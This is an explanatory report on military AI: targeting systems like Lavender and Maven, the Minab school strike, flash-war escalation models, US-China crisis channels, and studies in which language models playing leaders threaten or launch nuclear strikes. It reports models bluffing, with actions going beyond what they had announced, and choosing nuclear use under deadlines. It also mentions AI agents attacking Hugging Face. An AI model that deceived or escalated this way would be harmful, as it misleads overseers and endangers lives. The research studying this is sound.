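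The error rate probably wasn't constant either. One officer said that on days with too few targets they lowered the score needed for an attack, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so a list of 37,000 names would include at least about 7,000 other people, though some of them would be Islamic Jihad fighters.

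Misidentification may not have been the main cause of civilian deaths. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Suppose 100 strikes each kill five bystanders, a number chosen only for illustration, and ten of the strikes target the wrong man. Perfect identification would prevent those ten strikes, saving ten men and 50 bystanders, but the other 90 would still kill 450 bystanders. A stricter limit on civilian deaths would have saved many more people than better software.

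### Maven and the war in Iran

The Pentagon has disclosed more about Maven than Israel has about Lavender. Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now shows sensor data, possible targets and available weapons on one map. CSIS cites exercises in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. The exercises are impressive evidence of speed, but they can't show how often the targets would be right in a war.

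American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed in the first week that it was using AI to manage data. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions, according to RTÉ.

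Maven's contribution is less certain. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war. The Decoder writes that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. (Its developer, Anthropic, is in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use it.) That number is suspiciously close to the number of targets struck, and the military may have prepared many of those targets long before the war. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that the scale and pace of the strikes in Iran were new, but that AI had been part of targeting for years.

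On the first day, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report on an unpublished Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the American target database still listed it as a military site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says an analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database. A UN-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

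Nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school by itself. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in that data, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account from CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources instead described people who trusted software too much. Both accounts could be true of different staff or programs. Haste would help explain either failure, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the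 order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise the targets.

### Why people approve a machine's mistakes

Automation bias had killed people in war long before Maven. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the Patriot's computer classified the jet as a missile attacking the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

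The crews had good reason to hurry, because a real missile could have killed them within moments. Lavender's users had no such deadline when the target was a man asleep at home. If they really spent 20 seconds on each target, it was because the army wanted more targets.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people defer to a machine. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to follow it too readily, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, and so did whether the adviser was presented as highly competent.

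The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and nobody would die if they were wrong, so trained officers might behave differently. But the result suggests that a short course on AI may not fix the problem, because an officer who has learned just enough to trust the system may check it less than one who has never used it.

Automation bias also explains only part of how Lavender was used. If the witnesses are right, officers knew that about one in ten of its flags was wrong, and the army accepted those errors as part of the campaign. More sceptical officers would have made little difference unless the army had given them time to investigate and permission to reject targets.

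### Can better targeting spare civilians?

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it should reduce civilian deaths. An army that knows who is inside a building can wait until civilians leave, use a smaller bomb or call off the attack. The Israeli military has said that Gospel allows precise strikes with minimal harm to civilians. A Central Command spokesman, quoted by Jewish World Review, said that AI screens data first so that analysts can concentrate on verification. One of Lavender's users told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

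Minab is some of the best evidence for their view. A system that connected the analyst's note to the target database might well have saved the school. Software can also compare every target with recent satellite images, which a small staff couldn't do for 1,000 targets in a day. According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies people may have missed.

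The death toll in Gaza is very hard to reconcile with minimal harm to civilians. By late November 2023, Gaza's authorities had counted about 14,800 dead, while the Israeli army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. Even the higher estimate would mean that about 80% of the dead were civilians, although the count probably missed some militants whose bodies lay under rubble or in tunnels. Nobody knows how many of the strikes involved AI. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could improve targeting, but concludes that Israel seems to have used it more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

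Greater accuracy can also be accompanied by more deaths. If AI halves the number of civilians killed per strike but lets an army carry out ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians die. The death toll also depends heavily on the limits that commanders set. An American general told a defence magazine that in the campaign against Islamic State, the permitted number of civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander. Neither Israel nor the United States has published the data needed to compare similar strikes with and without AI, so the claim that AI spares civilians, though plausible, is largely untested.

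### When a strike widens a war

Iran responded to the attack that killed Khamenei by firing missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases across the Gulf and at other parts of the Middle East, according to The Defense Post's *Israel Spent Years Hacking Tehran Traffic Cameras to Track Khamenei Before Strike*. Israel's surveillance of Khamenei didn't cause the war by itself. A person briefed on the attack told the Financial Times that planning had taken months, and Israeli intelligence officials called the killing a political decision.

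But officials did adjust the operation once they knew when Khamenei would meet his senior aides, even though talks between the United States and Iran were due to continue the following week. Sima Shine, a former Mossad official, told the newspaper that intelligence successes create an appetite for more. If she is right, software that makes leaders easier to find will also make governments more tempted to kill them.

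AI may also prolong wars by supplying new targets when a military would otherwise run out and have a reason to stop. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the Israeli air force ran out of worthwhile targets after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. A senior official has since said that AI can generate targets faster than the military attacks them. A longer war gives other countries more time to join and leaves more opportunities for mistakes.

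One such mistake would be hitting a country that isn't in the war. In May 1999, American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency and that military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The error was much like the one at Minab. The embassy bombing led to angry protests but no fighting, perhaps because China and the United States weren't already close to war. If a strike like this happened during a battle over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might not believe it was an accident.

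The most dangerous error would be hitting a system that also serves nuclear forces. The White House's count for Iran included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but a similar list for Russia or China could include radars that warn of nuclear attack and bunkers that relay launch orders. A small-scale example came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir.

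Software could identify such a radar correctly but have no record of its nuclear role. If a strike destroyed the radar, the country that owned it might suspect that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun, especially if its enemy also had AI that could track those forces. A list of places that must never be attacked would reduce this danger if somebody kept it up to date and connected it to the target database.

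## Could fast automated responses start or widen a war that nobody intended?

Automated weapons on opposing sides could probably turn an accident into a deadly clash before anyone had time to intervene, though no known war has started this way. Most such clashes would be short, because the forces nearby would run out of missiles or targets. A clash would become a war if other forces joined in automatically, or if leaders decided to avenge the deaths. Governments seem to retaliate less for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a crew, but that restraint depends on a person having time to decide.

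### The flash crash and the flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, calls this kind of runaway clash a "flash war". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described armies that have to speed up to match each other, until their systems interact too quickly for people to control the escalation. This pressure seems real, since Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI partly to act faster than their adversaries.

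Scharre takes the idea from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, investors had lost roughly $1 trillion, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. American regulators traced much of the fall to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. It was instructed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs, also following their instructions, bought the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster.

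Weapons could interact in a similar way. Suppose a patrol drone drifts off course and a ship's defences shoot it down. The drone owner's shore battery automatically fires at any ship that attacks, and the ship automatically fires back. Each side may have tested its own software thoroughly, but neither has tested it against the other's, because both keep their software secret.

The crash ended after the Chicago exchange's computers halted trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Regulators later added circuit breakers for individual stocks. Scharre's central point, in a Foreign Policy article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), is that battlefields have no equivalent of these circuit breakers. The exchange could halt trading for everyone because every trade in the contract passed through its computers, but enemies share no such system. The exchanges also cancelled thousands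 of the worst trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

In other ways the analogy makes war look more dangerous than it is. A trading program can act thousands of times a second and never runs out of orders, but a missile takes time to arrive and a ship carries a limited number. When trading programs withdrew from the market in 2010, the crash got worse because prices fell further without buyers, whereas a weapon that stops firing makes a battle calmer. Many of today's automatic weapons only shoot down incoming missiles and drones, and don't attack whoever launched them. If both sides had only such defences, the exchange would stop after the first attack. Cyber operations are probably closer to the stock market, since software can strike back in seconds at almost no cost.

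### A model of the loop

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, used a pair of equations to describe arms races in the first half of the twentieth century:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains each country, and g and h represent standing grievances. The race settles down if the product of the restraint terms, ab, is greater than the product of the reaction terms, kl.

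An exchange of fire needs only a simpler version:

force of the nth reply = force of the first attack × rⁿ

The number r is the size of each reply divided by the size of the attack before it. If each reply uses 20% more force than the attack it answers, r is 1.2, and the tenth reply is about 6.2 times as large as the first attack. At 30 seconds a reply, the tenth comes five minutes after the first attack.

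| Size of each reply | Tenth reply (5 minutes) | Twentieth reply (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less than the last | 0.11 times the first attack | 0.01 times |
| Same as the last | 1 time | 1 time |
| 20% more | 6.2 times | 38 times |
| 50% more | 58 times | about 3,300 times |

The 20% is invented, but escalation at that rate doesn't require aggressive commanders. Suppose both armies program their weapons to reply with exactly as much force as they receive, but their sensors overestimate that force by 20%. Each side would think its response was proportionate, while the exchange grew at the rate in the third row.

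The exchange dies out if r is below 1. When the two sides have different ratios, it dies out if the product of those ratios is below 1. If one side replies with 50% more force than it received and the other with 40% less, each pair of replies shrinks the exchange by a tenth, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. One restrained side can therefore be enough to end the exchange, but that side takes more damage than it inflicts, and its commanders may not tolerate this for long.

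Ammunition also limits the exchange. Suppose two ships carry 96 missiles each, and the first ship opens by firing four. By the tenth reply they're firing about 25 at a time, and the first ship runs out roughly a minute later. The exchange can keep growing only if other ships, aircraft and bases join in. The danger therefore depends a good deal on whether a military connects its automatic weapons across a whole region, so that an attack on one ship triggers a response from all of them.

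A thirty-second reply is also very fast, though it is plausible in cyberspace, at close range, or if a system responds as soon as it detects a launch. A cruise missile flying a little below the speed of sound needs about 12 minutes to cover 200 kilometres. If both sides waited to see what had been hit, ten replies would take two hours, and leaders would have time to speak to each other.

People can also break the loop. If the officer responsible for each reply has a 20% chance of stopping it, the exchange reaches a tenth reply only about 11% of the time. This assumes the officers' decisions are independent, which they probably wouldn't be, since an officer who has just watched a friendly ship burn may be less willing to hold fire.

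There is no public evidence of the value of r for any real pair of armies. It would depend on secret rules of engagement and on software that engineers keep changing. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking. This is a fair criticism of the flash war argument, which for now rests mostly on an analogy and on arithmetic like this.

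### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation that works closely with the Pentagon, has explored this question in a wargame with human players. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the game, which was set in a future conflict in East Asia and gave the players forces that included autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy these systems had, and they changed the settings during the conflict to show resolve. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

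Scharre argues that armies will automate because they need speed. In the game, players also automated to send a message, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. The threat is convincing because the driver can no longer swerve. But it works only if the opponent notices, and a software setting is much harder to see than a steering wheel on the road.

Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Deterrence has mostly involved people trying to understand other people. With autonomous weapons, people also have to guess how a machine will interpret their actions, and machines have to interpret both people and other machines. If a captain turns his ship away to avoid a fight, the other side's software might classify the turn as a move into a better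 firing position.

A single game can show that a path to escalation is believable, but it provides very little evidence of how likely that path is. If only one in twenty such games ended in unintended escalation, RAND would still have had a 5% chance of seeing it in the one game it played. The designers also decided how fast the imaginary systems were and what they did, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how the players reach their decisions. The RAND game was useful by that standard, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios and checking new weapons for their potential to escalate a conflict.

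Later research has done little to settle this question. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, so the games test the effects of suspicion better than the effects of speed. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries and concluded that nobody yet knows why such players escalate.

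### Losing a drone instead of a crew

The best evidence against the idea that unmanned weapons make escalation more likely comes from wargames run by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and former US Air Force intelligence officer. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that in 2017 he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, which had to propose responses after an enemy shot down an aircraft. The teams played nearly identical games, except that three were told the aircraft was an MC-12, a surveillance plane with a crew of four, and the others were told it was a drone.

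Lin-Greenberg wrote in War on the Rocks that the teams that lost a drone escalated less. Lin-Greenberg (2022) calls this "remote-controlled restraint" in the published paper, *Wargame of Drones*. The idea is that nobody has died, so leaders have less reason to want revenge and can more easily let the matter drop.

There were only seven teams, so even if every team that lost a crew had escalated and no team that lost a drone had, chance alone could produce that split about once in 35 tries. Still, the random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than RAND's single game, which had no comparison group.

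A real case soon followed on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, at a time of high tension between the two countries. The World (2022) argues that the incident could have started a wider war and didn't because the aircraft was a drone. Donald Trump said at the time that he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him about 150 people would die. He said that many deaths would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American plane flying nearby.

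Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, and about a week after the rocket attack it killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. The two cases fit Lin-Greenberg's theory well, though they differ in other ways. One important difference is that a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad between the bombing and Soleimani's death.

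The evidence on drones does little to answer Scharre, however. Trump's restraint mattered because he could still cancel the strike. In the model above, ten minutes is long enough for twenty replies. Software that automatically attacked any battery that shot down an American aircraft would have killed the battery's crew before he asked how many people would die, and Iran would then have had deaths to avenge. The evidence is reassuring about unmanned aircraft when people have time to consider how to respond to a loss, but much less so about automated retaliation.

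If losing a drone matters little, there may also be more incidents. Lin-Greenberg himself argued in an earlier version of the paper (2018) that drones make governments use force more often but help to limit escalation in a crisis. *The Remote Revolution*, Vercesi's (2026) report on a talk Lin-Greenberg gave in February, says he now calls these the "moral hazard effect" and the "escalation control effect". According to Small Wars Journal, drones likewise let governments and armed groups use force when they otherwise might not have, and this has begun to change norms about violating other countries' sovereignty.

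Which effect is larger depends on a simple product:

serious escalations per year = incidents per year × chance that each one escalates

Suppose two rivals have two incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 5% chance of serious escalation. That averages one serious escalation a decade. If drones cut the chance to 1% but raise the number of incidents to 20 a year, the rate doubles to one every five years. At these odds, drones make the rivalry safer only if incidents grow less than fivefold. Lin-Greenberg's games measured the chance of escalation, but measuring how often incidents occur would require counting real ones over many years.

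Wars fought mainly by drones may not stay bloodless. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that, for political reasons, people will probably still have to suffer and die for wars to end. A government that has lost only machines may be slow to retaliate, but it may also have little reason to give up.

### Hotlines, and a promise to keep people involved

The United States and China have a poor record of talking during crises. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying a South China Morning Post report. Kelly, Mishra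 and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI crisis.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. The channel seems designed mainly for civilian accidents. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect alerts about AI agents breaking into foreign networks or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, says leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

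Before the alert channel could work, the US and Chinese governments would have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

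Even a well-run hotline would be too slow to stop a five-minute exchange of fire. Before one army could warn the other, it would have to realise that its own software was responsible, and OpenAI took about a week to realise this after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A hotline would be much more useful once the first shooting had stopped. A quick and believable message that the attack was an accident might prevent a war even after a few hundred deaths.

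A newer promise bears more directly on weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this promise. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

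The word "major" leaves a large gap in the promise. In a flash war, each reply is only slightly larger than the one before, so no single reply has to be a major operation. Every step could comply with the promise while the exchange grew into a battle. A person might also approve the first attack and leave the software to handle the replies.

The two militaries are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which they agreed in September to sign as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). By mid-November, disagreements between the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department over its scope had slowed the talks, according to Kommersant's *США и Китай пытаются согласовать военный меморандум перед саммитом в Шэньчжэне*, which also relays reporting from the South China Morning Post. Experts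 cited in the Kommersant article complain that existing arrangements suit only tactical incidents, such as collisions at sea or in the air, and couldn't manage a crisis over Taiwan. But a flash war would probably begin as a tactical incident, so these arrangements may be more useful than they seem.

One of them is a set of rules on how American and Chinese ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers from both countries met in Shanghai in November and reviewed how well they had followed the rules. Rules like these don't depend on anyone answering a telephone, and they could prevent the first shot, especially if both navies also wrote them into the software of their unmanned vessels.

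The closest thing to a circuit breaker would be a limit in the weapons' software, such as a rule that they may intercept missiles automatically but need a person's approval to attack the launcher. Neither side could easily check the other's code, but a military can adopt such a limit alone, and in the model one side's restraint can be enough to end the exchange. However, that side might lose a ship that a faster reply would have saved.

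## What do language models recommend in simulated crises?

Language models that play leaders in simulated crises often threaten nuclear war and sometimes start one. How often depends heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never chose a nuclear strike in one test and almost always chose one in another. The experiments give good reason to distrust a model's advice in a crisis, but they can't show how often that advice would be dangerous or whether a leader would follow it.

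A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that answers written requests in ordinary prose. Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. A model used this way is a decision-support system, and it may affect which options a commander sees and how risky each one looks.

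### The first experiments, in 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues invented eight countries, gave each a history and aims, and had a language model play all eight for 14 simulated days. Each day the model picked actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

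According to Elbaum and Panter, who later reused the design, all five models escalated early and none had de-escalated by the end. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that nuclear use was rare. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive model and the only one not trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer. That training may have restrained the other four, but a comparison with only one model is weak evidence for this.

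In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. According to a cautious summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed.

### Three models with nuclear weapons

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London ran a harsher test with three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

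On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

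| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games with a threat of strategic attack, or worse | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games with all-out nuclear war | None | One, by choice | Two, both by accident |
| Actions close to what the model had announced | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
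| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets near the fighting, while strategic ones can destroy cities far away. The first row may be somewhat too high, because Payne seems to count every game in which a model reached or passed the level of a tactical strike, and two of the higher levels are only threats.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that his rules discouraged concessions, and a person who wanted to win might not have conceded either. A side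 that did less than its opponent lost territory, deaths didn't count in the score, and in one scenario he told the leaders that appearing weak would cause their partners to defect.

Claude's announcements became less reliable as the stakes rose. At low levels of force, it did roughly what it had announced 84% of the time. When its actions fell between a nuclear demonstration and a limited strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. This matters for hotlines, because an opponent has little reason to believe a promise of restraint if earlier messages understated what followed. Threats also didn't work well. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

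### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve ended at a fixed turn between the 12th and the 20th, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Having a deadline affected GPT-5.2 more than the other two models. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of its six games without a deadline, and it lost to every rival. In its eight games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six.

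Restraint can mean certain defeat near a deadline. GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn of a contest over rare minerals and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It acknowledged that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Testing only in the open-ended games would have made it look like the safest of the three models.

Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios' stories. In two of his four deadline scenarios, the country or its government also faced destruction. In one, the leader learned that the enemy might launch within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the other, the instructions included the phrase "all options must be considered". But GPT-5.2 also became more aggressive in the contest over minerals, where nobody's survival was at stake, so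 the deadline probably had some effect of its own.

Accidents explain both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which is one step below all-out war. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, three steps below, and described them as strictly limited to military targets. Gemini had seen GPT-5.2 make nuclear threats without carrying them out, and expected a conventional attack.

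Stopping just short of the top gives little protection, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10%, and that jumps of one, two and three steps are equally likely. The equal odds are an assumption, because Payne gives only the range of jumps.

| Action the model chooses | Jump that leads to all-out war | Chance per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Several tactical nuclear strikes | Three steps | 3.3% |
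| Threat to destroy cities | Two or three steps | 6.7% |
| Final nuclear warning | Any jump | 10% |

A leader who threatened to destroy cities for five turns in a row would have about a 29% chance of an accidental all-out war. The game's designer set the accident rates, so these wars don't show how often real accidents happen. But they do suggest that a model's refusal to choose the worst option may not prevent it if the model is willing to choose the next-worst one.

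Gemini's all-out war was deliberate. It came on the fourth turn of the scenario in which the enemy was supposedly about to launch.

### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI asked models single questions instead of having them play a game. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons during a war, and the model must recommend a US response. The options are no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

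The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation. The rest were about arms control, whether to build a bomb, and whether to stop another country from building one. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Less than 2% of any model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

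The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This is a strict test, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give the same answer in all five runs on only about 44% of prompts. But that model would also give the same answer at least four times on about 84% of prompts, whereas the tested models did so on 67%. So the models were probably fairly consistent on some prompts and close to random on others. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others, which is a serious fault in an adviser.

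The models' advice also varied by country. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries do have doctrines that threaten early nuclear use. According to Elbaum and Panter, in an earlier benchmark with the same lead author, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That benchmark covered foreign policy more broadly, so the effect of the country may depend on the kind of question.

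Claude was among the least forceful models in simulated crises, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model opposed building a bomb in almost all of its answers.

### Why 23% and 86% are not comparable

The benchmark's rates look much lower than those in the tournament, but the two measure different things. Payne reports the share of games in which a model reached the level of nuclear use at least once, while the benchmark reports the share of single answers. A small chance per turn adds up over a game:

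chance of at least one use = 1 − (1 − chance per turn)ⁿ

Here n is the number of turns, which averaged about 16 in the tournament. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in 28% of games, and one with a 10% chance would do so in 81%. This calculation assumes that turns are independent, which is unrealistic because each side reacts to the other's last move.

The counting method therefore explains only part of the gap, since 28% is still far below the tournament's lowest figure of 64%. Almost any other difference between the tournament and the benchmark could explain the rest. The tournament had an opponent that retaliated, a winner and a loser, and a score that rewarded force. The benchmark had none of these, and its headline rate consists mostly of threats. Only GPT-5.2 took part in both.

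### Asking in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt could change a model's decision about a nuclear strike. In the scenario, two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds are already written, and the model advises Alpha in the tenth and last, when a nuclear launch would destroy Beta and guarantee victory with no possible retaliation. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or ethics.

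Nine models faced this choice in three situations, with Alpha losing, level or winning easily, and in four languages. Each combination ran 30 times. These are some of the launch rates:

| Model and situation | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% |
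| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% |

The size of the effect depended on the model and the situation. Using Japanese instead of English lowered Claude Sonnet's launch rate most when the two sides were level. It lowered Claude Opus's rate only when Alpha was losing, because Opus never launched in English in the other two situations. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

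A second experiment varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet in the situation where Alpha was already winning. With an English prompt, Claude launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%, so the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, and that models learn this in training. When reasoning in Japanese, Claude often brought up civilian deaths or the moral consequences without being asked to. That fits the theory, but the model produced its reasons and its decision together, so the reasons may not have caused the decision.

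Claude Opus wrote the translations, which could have affected the results for the Claude models, though the effect also appeared in Gemini. In the published examples, the models that refused to launch still chose full-scale conventional war.

Changing the language can also make a model more aggressive, so using Japanese is not much of a safety measure. When it was winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 100% of French and Portuguese runs. When the two sides were level, Claude Opus never launched in English but did so in 30% of Portuguese runs.

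### Can users make the models less aggressive?

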